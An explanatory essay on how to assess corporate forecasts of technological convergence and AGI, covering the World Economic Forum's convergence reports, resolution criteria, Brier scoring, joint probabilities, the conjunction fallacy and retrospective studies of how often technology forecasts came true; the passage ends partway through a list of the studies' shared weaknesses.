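# Assessing corporate forecasts of technological convergence, and the record of AGI predictions

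## What does a forecast of technological convergence claim?

Technological convergence happens when separate technologies combine in a single product, system or market. The smartphone, for example, combined computing, telephony, navigation and media, which had each needed a separate device. A convergence forecast predicts that several technologies will combine into a system or market that none of them would produce alone. Companies make such forecasts in strategy documents and investor presentations. Consultancies and international bodies make them too. The technologies are usually artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, quantum computing, biotechnology and new sources of energy. Many companies centre their forecasts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work.

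### The World Economic Forum's scheme

The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, is one of the fullest recent statements of the idea. It draws on a panel of experts and a survey of 2,000 senior executives in 18 countries. The report starts from the economist W. Brian Arthur's observation that new technologies arise as combinations of older ones and then become parts for the next. If Arthur is right, convergence is how invention ordinarily works, so a forecaster who predicts only that some technologies will combine is very unlikely to be wrong. The forecast is easier to get wrong if it also names the technologies, the result, the year and the winner.

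The report sorts current technology into eight domains:

- AI
- "omni computing", or computation spread across devices and networks instead of concentrated in data centres
- engineering biology
- spatial intelligence, the perception and modelling of physical space by machines
- robotics
- advanced materials
- next-generation energy
- quantum technologies

The forecast splits these domains into 238 components and grades each on a four-step scale of maturity: genesis (still experimental), custom-built, product and commodity. It then selects 23 combinations of these components, including robots that perceive and adapt to their surroundings, "digital twins" (live virtual copies of a factory or other physical system) and computers that are part quantum and part conventional.

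The list includes only combinations that already had applications across industries, so its 23 entries describe present activity. The 238 components could form 28,203 pairs, as well as larger groups. Because the list leaves out the combinations that failed, it cannot show how often combinations succeed.

The report's "3C" scheme describes what happens to the surviving technologies. In *combination*, technologies are joined to solve a problem. According to the report, the best results come from pairing an experimental component with a mature one. In *convergence*, used here in a narrower sense than usual, the combination lets firms move into one another's lines of business. In *compounding*, wider adoption cuts costs and brings in suppliers and common standards, which make the next round of combinations easier. The report's example is the electric car, whose battery costs fell by 90% in 15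 years while charging networks spread and regulators adapted.

A year later the same partners revised the scheme. In the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026), the three Cs run continuously and in parallel instead of following one another as stages. The foreword adds that convergent innovation "does not unfold on a predictable schedule". The report returns to the example of the electric car, which existed in the late 19th century and then stalled for decades, partly because batteries were poor and partly because nobody had built the charging, manufacturing and maintenance systems it needed. The scheme fits the stall and the later boom equally well. That may be fine in a tool for managers, which the report is meant to be, but it means the scheme makes no prediction that can be scored.

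### What carries a date

Very few predictions in either report name a future year. The World Economic Forum's 2025 report has three.

| Prediction | Starting point | End point | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots shipped per year | 18,000 in 2025 | over 1 million by 2030 | a little more than doubling every year |
| Cost of building a humanoid robot | about $35,000 in 2025 | about $17,000 by 2030 | a fall of roughly 13% a year |
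| Value of decentralised physical infrastructure networks | $30–50 billion in 2025 | $3.5 trillion by 2028 | growth of 70 to 117 times in three years |

The authors credit the shipment figure to the Bank of America Institute. The last row covers "DePIN", networks whose members earn blockchain tokens for contributing computing power, storage or sensor data. Its forecast is by far the boldest of the three and has the weakest support, since the authors write only that the sector "is projected to grow" and do not name whoever projected it. *Converging Frontier Technologies*, a trend page from the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization, repeats the number. Jakobson's *DePIN Will Grow to $3.5 Trillion by 2028*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site, changes "is projected to" to "will" in its headline and attributes the projection to the World Economic Forum.

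All three predictions concern costs or markets. Two of them, the cost of a humanoid robot and the value of the blockchain networks, appear in the "On the horizon" passages, which give the outlook for each domain. The technical advances in those passages have no dates, so a reader in 2035 could not call any of them wrong. Fusion power could cut energy costs dramatically "at scale". AI networks are expected to improve themselves without human help once autonomous reasoning has advanced far enough. Quantum technologies are "poised to enable entirely new capabilities".

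The 2026 report forecasts even less. Its charts of technical milestones cover 2014 to 2026, so they record the past. Its only figure for a future year is an estimate from another source that the United States may be short 10,100 to 19,900 surgeons by 2036. That estimate is relevant to demand for surgical robots, but not to what the robots will be able to do.

Forecasts of convergence express confidence more often than they give dates. The 2025 report concludes that the question is "no longer whether" convergence will reshape industries. Bheemaiah and Kuang, in *8 technologies, '3Cs' and one new innovation paradigm*, quote Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, to the same effect: "That journey has already begun." No one can check a forecast that something will happen unless it specifies when and to what degree.

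A forecast can give a date and still leave the scale of adoption unspecified. The Digital Cooperation Organization forecasts that in 2026 factory lines will combine AI vision for spotting defects, digital twins for planning and collaborative robots for carrying out the plans. The wording doesn't specify how many factories must do this, so a single factory would satisfy it.

### Five claims in one sentence

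Company strategy documents include sentences like this invented example, which contains five claims: "By 2035, AGI, humanoid robots and quantum computing will merge into a platform that transforms manufacturing, and we are positioned to lead it."

1. **Each component will mature.** Here that means three predictions about technologies at very different stages. On the World Economic Forum's scale, computer vision is close to being a commodity, while most quantum components are still experimental or custom-built. "Mature" also needs a purpose attached, because a robot good enough for a demonstration may be useless on a night shift.

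2. **The components will work together.** This does not follow from the first claim. The World Economic Forum's 2026 report describes headsets that read pilots' brain signals to tell whether they are overloaded. Several of the components are already commodities, and in one simulated-flight study a system of this kind identified with 87% accuracy whether pilots had taken in a cockpit alert. Yet nobody has deployed the technology commercially for this purpose, and the authors label their picture of its use a possible future scenario.

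3. **The result will be transformative.** Without a measure this is only an adjective. Some of the cases in the 2026 report do have one: software from the British supplier Octopus Energy, which decides when electric cars charge, cut users' bills by an average of £343 a year and peak household demand by 42%. Others show how far a working combination can be from a transformation. Black Lake, a Chinese company whose software reaches tens of thousands of small factories, uses generative AI to turn designers' ideas into files those factories can manufacture from. The service had completed a little over 230 small-batch orders.

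4. **It will happen by a stated date.** The date applies to the whole system, so the slowest component sets it, along with whatever time the joining takes. Electric cars had motors and wheels for a century before they had adequate batteries and somewhere to charge them.

5. **This company will profit.** The two reports do not quite agree on who wins. In 2025 the authors expected those who "move strategically now" to capture disproportionate value; in 2026 they gave the advantage to the organisations most ready to integrate new systems into existing work. Neither account picks out a particular firm in advance. Gains can also go to the neighbours, as when online sellers turned to outside delivery companies, which then took a share of the value.

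Each claim can fail even if the ones before it hold. The sentence comes true only if all five claims do, so it can be no more probable than the least probable claim, and is usually much less probable. The fifth claim matters most to an investor, but the evidence in a convergence document tends to concern the first, for which prototypes and benchmark scores are available.

### Why AGI sits at the centre

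In its summary of the 2025 report, the World Economic Forum calls AI the "connective tissue of convergence". It means AI of roughly the present kind, which reads sensor data, steers robots and predicts how materials will behave. Companies that give AGI this role are making a larger claim. A plausible argument for it is that combining technologies takes skilled work, such as designing parts, writing control software, running experiments and finding out why a prototype failed. A system able to do most economically valuable work could presumably do much of this, and so speed up the development of robots, materials and quantum computers at the same time.

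Some definitions of AGI make it an inventor of the other converging technologies as well as one of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, collects the definitions in use. One requires a system that can carry out original scientific research from hypothesis to experiment. Another requires a system that automates nearly all AI research, so that each advance speeds up the next. A system could meet the economic definition without meeting either of these, and the choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades.

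The doubtful step in the AGI-centred forecast is the one from thinking to building. In the life-science laboratories described in the World Economic Forum's 2026 report, AI already proposes more hypotheses and experiments than people can carry out by hand, so the bottleneck has moved to the laboratory work. The report describes a similar pattern across industries, where combining technologies tends to create new constraints where the digital part meets the physical one. A believer in the forecast can reply that robots will run the experiments, and the same report describes laboratories where they have begun to. But then the forecast depends on robotics as well as AGI, and robotics has to mature on its own, at least far enough to be useful. The two sides disagree about how much of the delay in each technology comes from a shortage of skilled thought, and how much from materials, testing, factories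 and permits.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

"AGI by 2035" can refer to at least three different events, which Sarma and colleagues separate as stages. *Capability existence* begins when a system with the predicted ability first exists anywhere, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* begins when widely used products or workflows include that ability. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, employment, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

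The interval between the stages has varied. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The first figure measures the time from adoption to economic effect and the second the time from launch to use, so a technology could easily spread within months and still take decades to raise productivity. The RAND researchers warn against assuming that past intervals will hold, and add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

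The stages can be used to sort predictions. A capability forecast is a prediction of what a technology will be able to do by a date, and it belongs to the first stage. A market forecast is a prediction of sales, users, profit or market size by a date, and it mostly belongs to the second. The figure of a million humanoid robots in the World Economic Forum's 2025 report is a market forecast, because it is a count of machines shipped and doesn't specify what they can do. In the invented sentence about 2035, the claims that the components will mature and work together are about capability, the promise of profit is about the market, and "transforms manufacturing" belongs to the third stage. The year could apply to any of these claims, and the company has not said which.

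Judging such predictions against experience requires a *base rate*, which is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. For the humanoid robot forecast, one reasonable class would be five-year sales forecasts for new kinds of machine. If 20 out of 100 such forecasts had come true (the numbers are invented), the base rate would be 20%. Someone who chose forecasts for consumer electronics instead might get a different base rate, and much of the argument about any forecast is over which class to use. The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it names. It is five years for the humanoid robots, three for the blockchain networks, and undefined for fusion "at scale".

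*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of many events, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting does not yet have enough of them. The World Economic Forum attaches no probabilities to the predictions in its reports, so their calibration cannot be measured.

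## How can such a claim be turned into a probability?

Forecasters can assign a probability only to an event that either happens or does not. The invented sentence about 2035 is too vague for this. It says that AGI, humanoid robots and quantum computing will merge into a platform that transforms manufacturing. It first needs *resolution criteria*, a written rule for deciding whether a forecast came true. A usable rule specifies an event, the threshold the event must reach, a date and a judge. A forecaster can then estimate the probability of each part of the claim, combine the estimates and score the combined forecast when the date arrives.

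### Event, threshold, date and judge

The table gives one possible rewrite of the invented sentence. Every row has the same date, 31 December 2035, and the same judge, a panel that neither the company nor its competitors appoint.

| Part of the claim | Event and threshold |
|---|---|
| AGI | One AI system does the work of skilled staff in at least 80 of 100 listed occupations, at no more than their cost |
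| Humanoid robots | A robot on general sale works factory shifts for a month without human help |
| Quantum computing | A quantum computer solves a manufacturer's design problem more cheaply than any conventional computer can |
| Merging | Suppliers have the control software and safety approvals to run such machines as one system |

Other thresholds would be just as legitimate but would give different probabilities. AGI becomes less likely if the rule requires 95 occupations, and robots become more likely if a week of shifts is enough. "Transforms" and "lead" also need thresholds, perhaps a tenth of the world's factory output for the first and the largest share of sales for the second. The calculations below omit those two claims, so their results are upper limits on the probability of the full sentence.

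A prominent forecast from October 2026 lacks most of these elements. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Nathan Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, introduced the ninth edition of an annual survey that ends with predictions for the next twelve months (Benaich, 2026). The last of the nine new predictions in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* is, in full, "AGI 2027." Others on the list are far more specific. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents, which anyone could check by reading the two companies' rules.

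In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether the forecast can be graded, Lee (2026) objects that the forecast does not define AGI. The expert panel LEAP, by contrast, defined AGI before estimating a date, roughly as AI that outperforms top specialists at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the human cost. The forecast's deadline is also unclear. If the next edition also appears in October, a system announced in November 2027 would arrive within the named year but after the grading.

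A bet with a similar deadline has all four elements. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for AI. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Four are within reach of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need an expert's skill, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases. The other four are at the limit of what the most able people can do, and include Nobel-calibre discoveries. To reach eight, AI systems must do at least two of these.

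The two men also agreed that ten completely separate systems would not count, and that each task should require no more than about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A panel acceptable to both sides will judge the bet, and it can count a task as feasible even if no company has tried it. Whether a work is "Pulitzer-caliber" still depends a good deal on the judges' taste. The bet includes no physical tasks, so Brundage could win it without any progress in robotics.

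The stakes of the bet imply a probability. Brundage's side gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus's side gives $2,000 if Brundage wins. Treated as an ordinary wager, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. The stakes imply almost nothing about Marcus's own estimate, because the odds favor him whenever Brundage's chance is below 91%, and both men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the terms.

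Barnett (2020) posted the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on the forecasting site Metaculus. The prediction market Manifold has a copy with the same criteria. A single system must meet all the criteria, including reliably passing a two-hour Turing test, in which judges question the system and try to tell it from a human. In October 2025, the Metaculus estimate was October 2033. The estimate for a companion question about the first "weakly general" system was August 2027, about six years earlier.

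### A forecaster who marks his own work

Benaich's team has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if a partial counts as half a hit. Under the State of AI Report's grading rule, each prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The team does not edit the wording afterwards, and it publishes a reason for every verdict.

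The rule has no outside judge, and some of the published reasons suggest generous marking. In 2021 the team predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy on a standard test with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's model reached 89.53% against a record of 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters, and the team recorded a hit. The team also predicted that an AI media company would face investigation for misuse during the 2024 US election campaign, and marked this as partial because "Not yet, but there's still time." Stricter marking would lower the score, but finding out by how much would require regrading all 69 predictions.

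The team argues that 48% is better than it looks because most of its predictions concern unusual events. That is partly fair, but the list also contains safer predictions. For example, the team correctly predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. Many of the misses were right about the direction of events but too early. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. That was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

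The 2025 predictions had the fewest full hits of any year, with two hits, five partials and three misses. Four of the five partials had combined two events. One predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order, but the team found no such ruling. Another predicted that opposition to data centres would sweep the country and sway the 2026 elections. Opposition did become a campaign issue, but the team published its verdict in October, before the vote. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists the data-centre prediction among the successes but discloses its partial grade. Lee notes that the 2026 edition has a stricter principle, which is to grade a prediction on all its conditions and not on the easiest one.

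Neither of the two correct predictions combined separate events in this way. Ten predictions are a very small sample, but the pattern is relevant because a convergence forecast combines four or five events.

### Scoring a probability

Hits and misses are enough for a forecaster who only ever says yes or no. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance needs another measure, and the usual one is the *Brier score*:

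Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability stated for an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared error, so lower is better. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives this form, which runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. Brier devised the original for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice as large.

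Suppose a company announces that three technologies "will" arrive by a certain date, which amounts to a probability of 1 for each. An analyst gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first arrives.

| Technology | Arrived? | Company's squared error | Analyst's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | yes | (1 − 1)² = 0 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Humanoid robots | no | (1 − 0)² = 1 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
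| Quantum computing | no | (1 − 0)² = 1 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Brier score | | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25, which is better than the company's score. If all three had arrived, the company would have scored a perfect 0 and the analyst 0.23. Overconfidence can therefore score well on a single batch of forecasts, but it usually does not over a long series. Brier warned that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 0.7 each time can expect a score of 0.21, and no other number does better. One who says 1 each time can expect 0.30.

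Brier also compared a forecaster's score with the score from always forecasting the base rate. In his example of ten forecasts, rain fell three times and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Answering 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. The difference measures what the forecaster knew beyond the base rate.

The State of AI predictions have no probabilities attached. A reader who treated each one as certain and counted partly correct predictions as failures would have a Brier score of 0.52 on the modern scale. Giving every prediction a 48% chance would have scored 0.25, although nobody could have known in advance to choose 48%.

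### Multiplying the parts

The *joint probability* of several events is the probability that they all happen. If the events are independent, meaning that one happening does not change the chances of the others, the joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives AGI a probability of 0.7 by the end of 2035, humanoid robots 0.4, quantum computing 0.2 and the merging of the three 0.5. The product is 0.028, or 2.8%, even though two of the four parts have at least an even chance.

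Independence is a strong assumption, especially in a forecast built around AGI, where the argument is that AI will speed up everything else. The general rule drops the assumption:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Each factor after the first is a *conditional probability*, an estimate of how likely one part is to succeed if the earlier parts have succeeded. If progress in one part helps the next, these estimates are higher than they would be for each part considered separately.

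| Part | Probability on its own | Probability if the parts above it succeed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid robots | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Quantum computing | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Merging | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| All four | 0.028 | about 0.08 |

Allowing for the possibility that the parts may help one another nearly triples the probability, to 8%, but that is still far below the certainty implied by "will". The probability cannot exceed 20%, which is that of the least likely part, quantum computing, and it would reach 20% only if success in quantum computing guaranteed success in everything else.

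Conditional estimates also have to be consistent with the separate ones. If robots have a 0.4 chance of success overall and AGI has a 0.7 chance, the chance for robots given AGI can be no higher than 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57, even if robots could never succeed without AGI. The 0.55 in the table is close to that limit and implies that robots would have only a 5% chance without AGI. An optimist who wants a higher number has to raise the overall estimate for robots and defend it.

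Links between technologies can also lower the joint probability. Robotics and quantum computing may compete for the same engineers and investment. Better AI on ordinary chips might solve the design problems that manufacturers had hoped to use quantum computers for, and then fewer people would pay to build those computers.

Small errors in separate estimates compound when a forecaster multiplies them. Assuming independence, the true product is 0.072 if each of the four estimates is too low by 0.1, and 0.007 if each is too high by 0.1. Because this range is tenfold, readers should take a result such as "2.8%" to mean "probably a few per cent, perhaps less than one".

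The claim also depends on the company's own success. If the company had a one in five chance of leading the market once the platform existed, the more generous estimate of 0.08 would fall to 0.016.

### The date of the whole

A convergence is complete only when its slowest part arrives, so the expected date for the whole is later than the expected dates for the parts, often surprisingly so.

Take three technologies that develop independently, each with a median arrival time of five years, so that each has an even chance of arriving within that time. Assume also that a technology which has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving in every year, about 13%. Statisticians call this an exponential arrival time. The chance that one technology has arrived by year *t* is then 1 − 2^(−t/5), and the chance that all three have is the cube of that. At year five it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in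 eight. The median date for all three is the year when the cube reaches one half:

(1 − 2^(−t/5))³ = 0.5, which gives t ≈ 11.4 years

| Number of parts | Chance that all have arrived by year 5 | Median date for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 years |
| 2 | 25% | 8.9 years |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.4 years |
| 5 | 3% | 14.7 years |

Suppose a strategy document uses a five-year forecast for each of three technologies and shows them merging in year five. The chance that all three will be ready by then is thus one in eight, and that doesn't account for the time needed to combine them.

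The delay is greatest when the technologies' arrival dates are uncertain and unrelated. An exponential arrival time has a long tail, so a technology may arrive after one year or after twenty. If engineers knew each date to within about a year either way (a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year), the median for all three would be only 5.8 years. If one breakthrough brought all three technologies at once, the median would be five years.

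### Why a detailed forecast feels likely

Adding a detail to a forecast often makes it more convincing but can never make it more probable. People who judge the more detailed version more probable commit what Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called the *conjunction fallacy*. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda to 142 undergraduates as a 31-year-old former philosophy student with a deep concern for social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of the students, but it cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

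Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". They had another group rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes less sense, and 82% still rated the longer statement higher. Practising physicians made the same error in their own field. In 91% of cases, they ranked a pair of symptoms, one typical of the patient's illness and one untypical, as more probable than the untypical symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more, and the error rate in Linda's case fell to 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

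The experiment closest to corporate forecasting took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely an outcome was in 1983, and asked another group about the same outcome together with a possible cause. Both groups answered on a nine-step scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Tversky and Kahneman had run a similar test with 245 students in April.

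| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland, and a break in relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices, and a 30% fall in consumption: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | California earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

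The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Separate groups saw the two versions, so no single forecaster gave contradictory answers. But the group that read the longer story gave the diplomatic break more than three times the probability that the other group did, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and forget to allow for the chance that the cause won't occur. An experiment about heart attacks supports this. In it, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers removed the causal link by asking about one man's heart attack and a different man's age, the error rate fell to 29%.

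Convergence forecasts are full of such links. For example, AGI designs better robots, the robots run more experiments, and the experiments improve quantum computers. Each step makes the next more believable, but every step has to happen for the forecast to come true. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but potentially very misleading as the main way to estimate its probability.

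### When multiplication gives too low a number

Splitting a claim into stages can also make its probability too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, Silver listed six stages of the nomination race that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%. Trump won the nomination.

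The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to warn against what he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He described three ways in which multiplying stages can go wrong:

- **The estimates are not really conditional.** A Trump who had already won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. Even forecasters who know they should allow for this tend to allow too little, because it is hard to imagine being so thoroughly surprised.
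- **Some stages are optional.** If there is another way to reach the outcome, failure at one stage does not rule it out.
- **People avoid extreme numbers.** Six stages at 0.5 give 1.6%, but six at 0.9 give 53%. Someone reluctant to write 0.9 can make almost anything look impossible by listing enough stages.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method, but his evidence does not support going that far. The nomination is a single case, and he conceded that a low probability in August 2015 might have been reasonable. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing bodies for later revival) would work, which multiplied the probabilities of the many things that must go right. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional and that he knew of no other likely route to success. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone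 called it a fallacy. In a comment quoted beneath the post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there had used it "all the time". This is only an anecdote, but it carries some weight because the tournament scored forecasts for accuracy.

The two warnings apply to different questions. The conjunction rule applies to the claim exactly as the company wrote it. If the claim names quantum computing, a platform without quantum computers does not fulfil it, even if the platform works well by another route. The rule matters most when a reader judges the whole story by how well its parts fit together.

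Yudkowsky's warning about optional stages matters when the company's story describes only one way to reach the outcome the reader cares about. A manufacturer deciding whether to rebuild a factory may not care whether a quantum computer is involved. The relevant probability then leaves out that stage. If the other conditional figures stay the same, it is 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.6, or about 0.23, nearly three times the 8% for the full claim. Counting other routes, such as wheeled robots in place of humanoid ones, would raise it further.

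His other two warnings apply to any list of stages, including the four in the tables above. One safeguard is to keep the list short and merge stages that would succeed or fail for the same reason. Another is to imagine reaching the last stage, with AGI and capable humanoid robots both on sale in 2033, and ask whether 0.35 still seems right for quantum computing or whether such fast progress would justify a higher probability.

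## How often have technology forecasts come true?

Researchers who checked old technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 76%. Forecasts about computing have mostly done better than forecasts about machines, materials or weapons. Much of the remaining spread comes from what each researcher counted as a success, so using one of these rates as a base rate requires knowing its scoring rule.

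### Five retrospective studies

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. People with general technical expertise were at most slightly more accurate than others, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason to doubt claims that a technology will "transform" an industry.

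In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which became a standard work of futurology. It lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel graded the list and judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields.

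*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale ("bingo", "okay", "not yet", "oops" and "what?"). About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was "okay" or better. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

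Kahn and Wiener also indicated how confident they were, which is rare in such books. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. His reading is supported by a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would have bet at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. They presumably gave every innovation on the first list a probability above 83%. A forecaster who gave each of the 100 innovations a 92.5% chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

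Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of about 300 forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the forecast horizon had a statistically significant effect. Under their strict timing rule, a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 for 2000, that meant between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14% of longer ones.

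Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when. The same team later enlarged the sample to 1,055 forecasts. Short-horizon forecasts and those based on numerical trends again did best, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

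Mullins (2018), a member of that team, then applied the method to forecasts of ten years or more in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, commissioned by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Mullins could check 435 of the 769 forecasts collected from 16 documents. Of the 128 about technology, 47 succeeded, or 37%. Economic forecasts did worst, at 18%. This time the success rate barely varied with the horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

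The last two figures are more than double the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-term forecasts. Part of the difference may be due to the documents, which Open Philanthropy picked partly for their analytical rigour. Many of the forecasts were also about population, which changes slowly, but the technology forecasts did about as well as the rest.

Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, but the test behind this conclusion was weak. It put a random guess's success rate at 21% and checked only whether any method did significantly *worse*. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time and still passed, because a shortfall that small could easily be chance. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single study that RAND published in 1964, so the result may reflect that study more than expert judgement in general.

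Kott and Perconti reported by far the best record. They collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76. The average was 0.87 for statements about sensing, computing and communication, and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

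Kott and Perconti used a generous rule, giving a statement full credit if a working system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, was on sale, or was in experimental use. But their grading was harsh in two respects. They deleted caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which turned cautious statements into flat predictions, and they published their grades two years before the deadline.

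### What counts as coming true

Suppose someone forecast in 1990 that hospitals would use cleaning robots by 2010, a manufacturer finished testing one in 2008, and hospitals started buying it in 2018. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full credit, because the robot existed by the deadline. Mullins would mark it as a failure, because hospitals started buying the robot after 2016, when the window for a 20-year forecast closes. Wise, grading in 2010, might have classed it as on its way to being fulfilled. Albright's judges would have had to choose between "okay" and "not yet", and the forecast would have counted as a miss if their average leaned even slightly towards "not yet".

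The window that Fye and colleagues and Mullins used also counts early arrivals as failures. That is sensible for a test of timing, but a company that promised a product "by 2010" has kept its word if the product appears in 2001. Mullins's figures for the separate methods add up to 423 events, of which 236 had happened at some time and 152 had happened inside the window. The success rate is therefore 36% for roughly the right date and 56% for any date.

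Mullins also reports that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but this is true only of forecasts of events that happened. Many of the other 187 forecasts were about things that still had not happened by 2018, and a forecaster who names a year for something that never happens is too optimistic.

Two of the studies graded forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* and got different results. Albright's panel counted about 45% of the book's 100 innovations as correct, whereas Mullins counted 12 of the 32 forecasts she checked, or 37.5%. The two sets of forecasts were not identical, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the scoring rule.

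The studies share some weaknesses that no change of scoring rule would remove:

- **Researchers can grade only what they can check.** Kott and Perconti discarded vague statements, and Mullins could not verify 43% of the forecasts that were specific enough to assess. Nobody knows how the discarded forecasts would have scored.
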